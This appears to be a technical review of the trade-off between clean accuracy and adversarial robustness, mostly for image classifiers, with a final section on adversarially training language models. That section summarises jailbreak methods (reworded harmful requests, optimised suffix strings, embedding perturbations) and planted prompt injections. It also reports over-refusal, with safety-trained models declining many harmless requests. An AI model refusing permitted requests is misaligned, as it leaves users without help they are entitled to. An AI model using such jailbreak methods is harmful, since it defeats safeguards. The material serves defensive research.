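As β rises, each point of robust accuracy gained requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2, but going from 1 to 5 loses another 5.3 points of clean accuracy and gains only 6 under attack. By the break-even formula, the first increase is worthwhile if more than about 19 per cent of inputs are attacked, and the second only above about 47 per cent. The robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high, since they come from a single 20-step gradient attack.

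The same increase in β, from 0.1 to 5, lowered clean accuracy on MNIST by 0.25 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because digits are easier to classify.

### Too little data

In the constructions described so far, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) object in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that such a classifier does exist for photographs, because people have no trouble with slightly altered ones. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can be robust and have good accuracy, but it may not show that a robust model can reach the highest benchmark scores.

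Raghunathan and colleagues offer a different explanation for the loss of accuracy, which applies even where a perfect classifier would be both accurate and robust. An example is a linear model that predicts a number by multiplying three measurements by three weights and adding the results. Suppose the true weights are 4, 0 and 5, and the only training example has measurements (0, 0, 1) and the correct answer 5. Many sets of weights fit this example. The training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, (0, 0, 5). Large networks can also fit their training data in many ways.

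The second example is (1, 1, 0), with the correct answer 4. It serves as extra, correctly labelled training data, as an attacked copy of the first example would. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (2, 2, 5). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right before, is now wrong.

The test inputs determine whether this does harm. Suppose that the measurements are uncorrelated and that the average square is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The model's expected squared error then rises from 16 to 44, although the extra example was perfectly correct. The general formula for the change is

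$$L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}} = v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

Here v is the change in the weights caused by the extra data, w is the remaining difference between the true and learned weights, and Σ is a matrix describing how the inputs vary. The first term is the benefit of the extra data and is never negative. The second can be negative if correcting one weight disturbs another that matters more. In the example, the terms are 44 and −72, so the error grows by 28.

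If the training data is varied enough to determine every weight, w is zero and the extra data can't do harm. If this explanation is right, the loss of accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images.

Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Both results might be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent theoretical work by Min and others in which a weak attacker causes a loss of accuracy that first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. The two experiments may have covered different parts of that curve. With an attacker strong enough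 to change the correct answer, the loss remains however much data there is.

If the cause is limited data, unlabelled pictures may be a cheap remedy. The method is called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with an ordinary loss and a loss on attacked inputs.

In the linear example, the unlabelled inputs show that the second measurement varies far more than the first. Robust self-training still fits both labelled examples, but among the weights that do so, it uses those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. These weights are roughly (3.6, 0.4, 5), and their expected error is about 1.5, compared with 16 for the ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear models with noise-free answers and unlimited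 unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

In real networks, which don't meet those conditions, the accuracy loss shrinks but doesn't disappear. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, trained with and without 500,000 unlabelled images, for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy, labelled data only | Clean accuracy, with unlabelled data | Robust accuracy, with unlabelled data |
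|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled pictures also help the ordinary model a little, so the fair comparison is within each column. The accuracy gap narrows from −7.9 to −4.6 points. Robust accuracy, which was 45.8 per cent without the extra pictures, also rises. The experiment does not show whether the remaining gap is due to wrong labels in the second step, a collection that is still too small, or something inherent in the task.

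The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the picture, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent, even without unlabelled data. Learning to recognise a tilted cat probably helps a model recognise cats in general.

### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) directly challenge the idea that the trade-off is inherent. Robustness might lower accuracy if pictures of different classes lay too close together, so they measured how close the pictures are. For each picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label, measuring distance by the channel where the two differ most, as the ℓ∞ budget does. The table gives the smallest distances, on a scale where each channel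 runs from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets. Every distance is more than twice the attacker's budget, as a robust classifier requires. On CIFAR-10, images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels out of 255 in some channel, and the attacker can change each channel by at most 8.

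Yang and colleagues then prove that classes this far apart allow a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cat class and, by the CIFAR-10 figures, at least 54 from any other class. After the attack it is at most 8 from the cat class and at least 46 from any other, so the classifier still labels it a cat. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. In their view, the construction by Tsipras and colleagues is unrepresentative because its classes overlap. Its weak features follow bell curves, which have no end, so any set of weak-feature values could come from either class.

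This argument has a gap, which Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The theorem is about every picture that could occur, but they could measure only the pictures in the collections. The gap matters more than they suggest, because the overlapping task with 100 weak features would pass the same test. For two examples from opposite classes to lie within 1.2 of each other (twice the budget of 0.6), all 100 weak features would have to differ by less than 1.2, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10²⁵. A sample of 50,000 examples contains roughly 600 million pairs from opposite classes, so it would almost certainly contain none that close. Yet the trade-off is provable in this task, so finding classes far apart in a finite collection doesn't rule out an inherent trade-off.

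Building the perfect classifier would also require every possible picture of a cat, which no training set contains. A collection of distinct photographs with randomly assigned labels would probably pass the distance test too, even though the labels would contain no pattern to learn. The result shows that the benchmark pictures themselves don't make a loss of accuracy unavoidable. It doesn't show whether any training method could find the perfect classifier from 50,000 examples, which is the question that matters to a developer. There is also a proof that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning.

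Yang and colleagues suspect that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy, and their experiments partly support this. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network got 99.8 per cent of its training pictures right but 83.5 per cent of the test pictures, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network. On attacked pictures, the adversarially trained network got about 93 per cent right in training but 43.5 per cent in testing. It could fit the attacked training pictures, but what it learned didn't carry over well to new ones.

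If so, standard remedies for overfitting should reduce the loss. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On the house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. The best ordinary model scored 96.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and the most accurate robust model was still 7.4 points behind the ordinary one.

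Their results for TRADES also suggest that the dataset alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost to robustness. Raising β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered their clean accuracy by only 0.5 points and raised accuracy under a 10-step attack by 4.9 points, a much better trade-off than Zhang and colleagues got from a similar increase.

### Training pictures that buy no robustness

Researchers still treat the trade-off as a fact of current practice. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as known, and says that many methods lower clean accuracy because they achieve robustness by restricting the model's flexibility. The paper mentions this as background to a more efficient method of adversarial training, and doesn't test whether the trade-off is inherent.

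Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, look for the cause in particular training images. Some earlier methods gave images near the decision boundary more weight in training, while others altered them less. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Wang and colleagues selected the images that the model classified correctly but that an attack of 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. They then weakened or removed the alterations to these images during training. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. When they did the same to images further from the boundary, robustness fell sharply.

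One explanation is that a fully altered picture near the model's decision boundary contains little that the model can learn and apply elsewhere. The model bends its boundary around the picture anyway, which causes mistakes on new inputs. If that is right, some of the lost accuracy on ordinary inputs brings no benefit, and better training could recover it even in a task with an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

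Researchers have so far recovered only a small amount of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues combined weaker alterations near the boundary with an extra loss term that encourages the model's output to change smoothly between altered versions of a picture. The table compares this method with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages of three runs, with robust accuracy measured using AutoAttack.

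| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, new method | Robust, standard | Robust, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 87.54% | 50.96% | 51.76% |

Both measures improve, which couldn't happen under a strict trade-off if standard training were already doing as well as possible. On the larger network, though, the gain in clean accuracy is well within the variation between runs. The main comparisons include no undefended model, but the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that Raghunathan and colleagues trained on labelled data alone scored 95.2 per cent, nearly 8 points higher than the new method.

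## Adversarially training an image classifier

Researchers have recovered little of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, so developers who want a robust image classifier must decide how much accuracy to give up. The amount lost depends largely on four settings: the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps, the share of unaltered images in training, and the point at which training stops. It also depends on the number of training images, which brings robust training into conflict with data minimisation.

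### Choosing the budget

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at five budgets, then attacked each version at every budget. The table gives their results for a WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
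| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.37% | 25.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 85.66% | 44.23% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 85.56% | 57.17% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 84.95% | 63.09% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 80.94% | 60.88% | 37.51% |

Each doubling of the budget lowers clean accuracy by more than the one before. Training at 1/255 lowers it by only 0.7 points and raises accuracy against attacks of that size from 25 to 86 per cent. By the break-even formula, this is worthwhile once about 1.1 per cent of inputs are adversarial examples. Training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 9 points and, against attacks of 8/255, breaks even at about 19 per cent.

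Training with too large a budget can reduce robustness as well as accuracy on ordinary pictures. If attackers can't exceed 4/255, the model trained at 8/255 is worse by 4.5 points on ordinary pictures and by 2.2 on attacked ones, so the benchmark's 8/255 is not a safe default. Too small a budget leaves a model vulnerable to larger attacks. The model trained at 1/255 gets only 7 per cent of pictures right when the attack is 8/255.

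The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the images. On CIFAR-100, adversarially training the same network at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, from 78.4 to 60.2 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images taken from ImageNet, training at 1/255 lowered it by only 0.8 points. Budgets above 8/255 greatly reduce clean accuracy even on CIFAR-10. Using a training method that needs less computation, Teymourian and colleagues got a clean accuracy of 79.9 per cent at 8/255 but 67.7 per cent at 16/255.

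Hou and Liu propose avoiding this choice with a single network that takes the expected attack budget as an extra input. Their WideResNet reaches 94.56 per cent on clean pictures, but only when that input is set for clean pictures. In their smaller ResNet-18, clean accuracy drops from 93.85 to 87.44 per cent when the input is set to 8/255. Hou and Liu claim that the method matches or beats separately trained models under every attack tested, but their AutoAttack results contradict this. At 8/255, the adjustable WideResNet scores 24.47 per cent, 13 points below the separately trained one.

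### Generating the attacked pictures

The usual way to alter the training pictures is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the budget and repeats this update:

$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient ∇L, so every channel changes by the full step size α. The projection then reduces any change larger than ε to ε.

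*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. For example, a channel with the value 120 might start at 125 after a random shift. If a higher value raises the loss, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the projection cuts it to 128. If the gradient's sign later reverses because other channels have changed, the value goes back to 126. Ten steps cover up to 20 levels, enough to cross the permitted range of 16.

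### The number of attack steps

With ten attack steps, each iteration of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count. Their unit is a forward pass, which runs a picture through the network. An ordinary iteration takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes two units in total because it needs the gradient only for the picture, not for the parameters, so ten steps take 20. The version they use, TRADES, adds one unit for the unaltered picture and six for the final update, which makes 27. The plain min-max version would need 23 by the same method, or a little under eight times as much as an ordinary iteration.

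More steps also lower clean accuracy, because a stronger training attack has much the same effect as a larger budget. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, increasing the steps from two to ten lowered clean accuracy from 87.27 to 83.34 per cent and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.69 to 47.17 per cent. Ignoring the extra computation, the eight additional steps are worthwhile only if attackers have altered more than about 47 per cent of inputs. Two steps seem the better choice for most uses, though few papers present them that way.

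### Mixing in clean pictures, and stopping in time

A developer can also train on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures. Hou and Liu varied the share of unaltered pictures used to train their adjustable network and split the rest evenly among the four other budgets. The table shows results for the WideResNet, with robust accuracy measured at 8/255 under a 20-step attack.

| Unaltered share | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
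|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.19% | 48.27% | 73.31% | 21.81% |
| 33% | 94.56% | 46.63% | 74.86% | 21.50% |
| 43% | 94.35% | 45.36% | 75.42% | 22.21% |
| 50% | 94.91% | 43.71% | 76.52% | 21.14% |

On CIFAR-10, going from 20 to 50 per cent raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points but lowers robust accuracy by 4.6. On CIFAR-100, it raises clean accuracy by 3.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.7. The direction of these changes is probably more reliable than the accuracy figures themselves, since the budget was again known in advance and AutoAttack would have given lower robust accuracies.

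The last setting is when to stop training. An adversarially trained model can overfit to its attacked training pictures, becoming better at withstanding attacks on those pictures but worse at withstanding attacks on new ones. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and got 84.07 per cent accuracy on clean pictures but only 31.29 per cent under AutoAttack. Teymourian and colleagues trained a similar network for 30 epochs and got 79.37 per cent on clean pictures and 46.15 per cent under AutoAttack. Overfitting would explain these results, but the two teams' training also differed in other settings.

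The remedy is to attack some held-out pictures periodically during training and keep the version of the model that withstands the attack best. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, do this with a 40-step attack, which is stronger than the attacks they train with. However, they take the pictures from the test set, which tends to make the final score slightly too high. A developer should instead set aside some training pictures, which leaves slightly fewer to train on.

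### One-step training and its collapse

Attacking in a single step reduces the computing needed for training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every channel by the whole budget at once, so each update takes two forward and two backward passes, compared with eleven of each for ten-step training. A common variant adds a random start.

One-step adversarial training works on some networks and fails completely on others. With a random start, a small network in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments reached 82.6 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 42.5 per cent under AutoAttack. The same method on a WideResNet-28 gave 84.1 per cent clean accuracy and 0.0 per cent under AutoAttack. Under the one-step attack used in training, the WideResNet scored 92.1 per cent, higher than on clean images. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It often sets in within a single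 epoch, and most one-step methods can't recover from it. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would think the model was improving.

Teymourian and colleagues trace the collapse to the attack's fixed step length, which lets the model lower its loss at the exact points the attack reaches without becoming more robust elsewhere. When they attacked a collapsed model with a single step of 5/255, it still classified 91 per cent of images correctly. With a smaller step of 3/255, accuracy fell to 38 per cent. A multi-step attack, which can end anywhere within the budget, reduced accuracy to below 1 per cent at both sizes.

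SORA varies the length of the attack's step. It compares the gradient that sets the attack's direction with the gradient at the altered picture, which the program already calculates to update the model. The two gradients agree if the loss rises in nearly a straight line between the original and the altered picture. If they disagree, a long step may overshoot the point where the loss is highest. In one run with FGSM, the agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the collapse was visible in the accuracies.

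SORA keeps a running measure of this agreement, v, which is 1 when the gradients match. Below that value, it sets the longest allowed step to

$$\alpha^*=\min\left(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

where channels run from 0 to 1. Each channel then moves by a random amount between 0 and α\*. With a budget of 8/255, the average step is 8/255 as long as v stays above about 0.68, and falls to about 5/255 when v is 0.5. Because v comes from earlier batches, the adjustment needs no additional passes.

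The table compares methods on an 18-layer network. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255. PathMNIST is a collection of small images of colon tissue. N-FGSM is an earlier one-step method that adds more random noise.

| Training | Forward and backward passes | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 each | 92.94% | 0.00% | 88.20% | 0.47% |
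| FGSM | 2 each | 83.80% | 0.00% | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM | 2 each | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 2 each | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, two steps | 3 each | 83.78% | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 each | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA performs about as well as N-FGSM and comes within 2.3 points of ten-step training with less than a fifth of the passes. It outperforms the older one-step methods on the tissue images in PathMNIST, where they collapse. Its robust accuracy there is 15 points lower than ten-step training's, though its clean accuracy is 7 points higher. Two-step training is a strong alternative. It uses one more forward and one more backward pass than SORA, and on PathMNIST its robust accuracy is 5.3 points higher and its clean accuracy 1.4 points lower.

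Part of SORA's lead over N-FGSM comes from tuning. Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's settings the same across datasets, reasonably arguing that a method isn't fast if finding settings that work takes several trial runs. When they halved N-FGSM's step size, its accuracy on PathMNIST under a ten-step attack rose from 18.8 to 37.1 per cent, compared with 43.6 for SORA, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.7 to 39.8.

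One-step methods can also fail at larger attack budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that N-FGSM fell to 0.00 per cent on CIFAR-100 at the largest of four budgets. Ten-step training kept only 4.13 per cent, so neither model would have been useful. Published comparisons of fast methods often mix different networks, settings and amounts of data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tests more than twenty of these methods under identical conditions and allows no additional images, real or synthetic.

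### Why robust training needs more pictures

Additional training images have improved robustness more than most changes to the training procedure. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different loss functions, network sizes, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data, then fitted a statistical model to predict each one's robust accuracy. The most useful predictors were whether the training data included synthetic images, the loss function and the network size.

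In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In a simplified version of their task, each example has 10,000 features, and each feature is +1 or −1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The pattern of +1s and −1s in the second class is the opposite of the pattern in the first. A learner estimates the first pattern by reversing the signs of the second-class training examples and then averaging all the examples.

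A classifier trained on a single example labels new ones with more than 99.99 per cent accuracy. The weights it estimates from that example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out across 10,000 features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.5 reduces this accuracy to almost zero by exploiting the weights that are wrong or exaggerated. Under attack, a classifier trained on five examples is right only slightly more than half the time, and one trained on ten is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

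This task has no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since a learner who knew the true pattern would almost never be wrong, with or without an attack. The only obstacle is a lack of data, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method can avoid it. If the noise stays at a level where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

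The first remedy was to add unlabelled photographs to the training data, as in the robust self-training of Raghunathan and colleagues. Researchers then turned to synthetic pictures, which removed the need to find suitable photographs. These pictures usually come from a diffusion model, which learns from real pictures how to turn random noise into new ones step by step. By 2023, some teams were training on as many as 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures.

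It's a little surprising that this works, because a generator trained only on the 50,000 real pictures can't add information about cats that those pictures lack, and the theorem still applies to a learner that builds a generator. The gains therefore suggest that ordinary adversarial training gets less out of the 50,000 pictures than it could. One likely reason is overfitting, which is harder when the model sees each picture only once or twice.

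### How far more data and computing can go

Debenedetti and colleagues found that robust accuracy grows roughly in proportion to computing raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, using ten times the computing would raise a model's robust accuracy from 60 per cent to about 61.4 per cent and increase its carbon emissions roughly ninefold. Their models trained on at most one million synthetic images, so the larger ones may have had too little data.

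Bartoldson and colleagues went much further in 2024. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. They also varied picture quality by changing the generator or the number of steps it took. To more than 200 training runs they fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For pictures as good as real ones, one of these is

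$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. The 0.48 remains however large both become. By their conversion from loss to accuracy, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. The best pictures they could actually generate leave a larger remainder, about 0.56, which would put the limit nearer 84 per cent.

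The formulas also indicated that earlier record models had been too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. This was about 1 percentage point higher than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and the same training budget. A smaller network also needs less computation to run once trained.

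Bartoldson and colleagues' best model had 366 million parameters and was trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures, mixed with some real ones. It scored 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack and 93.68 per cent on clean pictures. The clean score is much closer to ordinary accuracy than the 87.3 per cent that Raghunathan and colleagues got from labelled pictures alone, although Bartoldson's network was also about ten times as large. Without an undefended counterpart trained on the same pictures, we cannot tell how much the defence still lowered clean accuracy.

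Training this model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The paper puts human performance at about 90 per cent and estimates that reaching it with the same approach would take around 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited real data. That would take 25,000 of the most powerful processors then available about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the approach would still be impractical unless the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

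The human figure comes from a small study of the 2,629 test pictures that the model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team classified both the original and altered versions, and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered ones. Assuming that people would get all the other test pictures right, average human accuracy was 90.46 per cent. After adding GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the altered pictures were no longer recognisable as their labelled class. For 39 per cent of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, such as "dog" for an altered picture of a horse.

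Three colleagues are a small sample for a figure about people in general, and the close match with the predicted limit may be partly luck. But the finding weakens the assumption, common in work on the trade-off, that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label. On these tiny pictures it apparently does so about 7 per cent of the time. No classifier should be expected to give such pictures their original label, and the model's robust accuracy is 79.49 per cent when they are excluded.

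The record has risen little since Bartoldson and colleagues' result. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected, published between 2018 and 2024, the highest robust accuracy is 75.28 per cent, 1.6 points above theirs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the levelling-off near 90 per cent, and identifies the quality of synthetic images as an important influence on robustness. The newer training methods from Teymourian's and Hou's teams aim to reduce computation or increase flexibility on much smaller networks, and their robust accuracy stays below 50 per cent at 8/255 under AutoAttack.

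### The conflict with data minimisation

A developer who wants a robust classifier of faces or medical scans has a reason to collect more images, but the law on data minimisation allows only what the purpose requires. An organisation could argue that robustness is part of the purpose, since an identity check doesn't work if an altered photograph can fool it. It would still have to show that it needs more real images, which is harder given the success of synthetic ones.

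Synthetic images ease the conflict but don't resolve it. A model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27 per cent on clean images, 2.0 and 0.4 points below their best model. Whoever trains the classifier may therefore not need any real images. A hospital could train a generator on its scans and send only the output to a cloud provider. But the hospital would still hold the scans, and it would need enough of them to train a good generator. If it used a ready-made generator instead, someone else would still have had to collect the training images, and there may not be one for specialised scans.

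The output may not be anonymous either. A generator can reproduce some of its training pictures almost exactly, in which case the cloud provider receives a real patient's scan presented as synthetic. Like other models, it can also be open to membership inference. Training the generator with differential privacy would limit both risks but would probably make its pictures worse, and so make the classifier less robust. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, running one of the generators for 7 steps instead of 20 lowers the limit on robust accuracy from about 83 to about 76 per cent.

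## Adversarially training a language model

Developers adversarially train image classifiers to keep labelling pictures correctly under attack. With language models, they use adversarial training for two purposes. One is to make a model refuse harmful requests, however an attacker words them. The other is to make it ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page. The min-max idea applies to both, but the attacks, the loss function and the kind of performance that a model loses all change.

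### A loss with three parts

A language model can give countless harmful answers to the same request, so making one of them unlikely is not enough. *MIXAT* (2025) presents a training method, MixAT, that uses a three-part loss introduced by Mazeika and others in 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log P_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \hat{x})}_{\text{away}}\ \underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \hat{x})}_{\text{toward}}\ \underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

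Here x̂ is a harmful request after an attack, y_harm is a harmful answer to it and y_safe is a safe one. An ordinary request x and a good answer y come from a separate collection. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the average loss over many examples.

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Cutting its probability from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the loss by 2.3, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.3, without limit. The second term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely, but it can't go below zero. Only the third term penalises the model for getting worse at everything else.

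MixAT's safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and its ordinary examples come from a large set of general conversations. Few of these conversations sound dangerous, so the third term probably does little to stop the model from refusing harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

### Written attacks and perturbed representations

Some methods train the model on text attacks that someone could really send. An attack may be a persuasive rewording of a harmful request, or the request followed by a string of characters that a program has optimised to make the model comply. Finding such a string is slow because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. The R2D2 method trains on these strings and keeps generating new ones as the model learns.

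Attacking the numbers inside the model takes less compute than attacking its input text. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings by up to a set amount, using gradient steps much like those for images. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the numbers in the model's later layers. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so training on them may leave the model vulnerable to some attacks that people can type.

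MixAT combines the two. In about half of the training batches, it perturbs the embeddings of a reworded harmful request. In the rest, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request. The table gives the estimated cost of training Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The A100 and H200 are AI processors, and the H200 is newer and faster.

| Method | Attacks used in training | Processors and time | Cost |
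|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Optimised strings | 8 A100s, 16 h | $192 |
| CAT | Perturbed embeddings | 2 A100s, 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| LAT | Perturbed later layers | 1 H200, 1 h 40 min | $8 |
| Rewording only | Reworded requests | 2 A100s, 2 h 50 min | $9 |
| MixAT | Reworded requests and perturbed embeddings | 2 A100s, 4 h | $11 |
| MixAT with strings | As MixAT, with 10% optimised strings | 1 H200, 16 h | $80 |

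MixAT takes less time to train than CAT only because it runs for 300 steps instead of 760, as each step takes about 50 per cent longer. Using optimised strings for a tenth of the attacks raised the training time on one H200 from about two hours to 16.

These sums are small because MixAT starts from a finished model and trains only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's behaviour. MixAT cost about $53 even for a model with 32 billion parameters. Testing can take more computing than training. On one A100, training took the equivalent of eight hours, whereas generating optimised strings for 240 harmful requests would have taken six days per model.

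### What MixAT gained and lost

*MIXAT* compares the methods on 40 harmful requests, trying each one as written and with six kinds of attack. The strictest measure is the share of requests for which at least one of these attempts works. The paper also measures usefulness on several tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In MT-Bench, another language model scores the answers to open-ended requests. XSTest measures the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answers.

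| Model | Training | At least one attempt works | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Undefended | 100.0% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 77.5% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 33.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 70.0% | 54.8% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | LAT, retrained | 97.5% | 55.4% | 62.1% | 93.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | Rewording only | 77.5% | 56.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
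| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 55.8% | 54.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Undefended | 90.0% | 60.8% | 73.3% | 98.0% |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 82.5% | 58.0% | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama3-8B | LAT, as published | 40.0% | 58.3% | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 59.1% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Undefended | 100.0% | 81.1% | 85.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 80.7% | 70.3% | 47.2% |

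MMLU scores alone understate the performance lost to adversarial training. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT lowered the MMLU score by 0.4 points and R2D2 by only 0.1, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless XSTest requests after MixAT and two-thirds after R2D2. Llama3-8B with MixAT refused 60 per cent. The scores for open-ended answers also fell, by 7 points on Zephyr-7B and by nearly 18 on Llama3-8B.

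The way researchers score knowledge tests can hide these losses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A to D, which leaves the model no chance to refuse. The format of the questions also affects scores. Chatbots receive each message inside a standard template that marks who is speaking, but the MMLU scores in the table come from questions without it. With the template, R2D2 scored 47.8 per cent and the undefended Zephyr-7B 55.6, so R2D2's loss grew from 0.1 points to 7.8. MixAT still lost nothing with the template.

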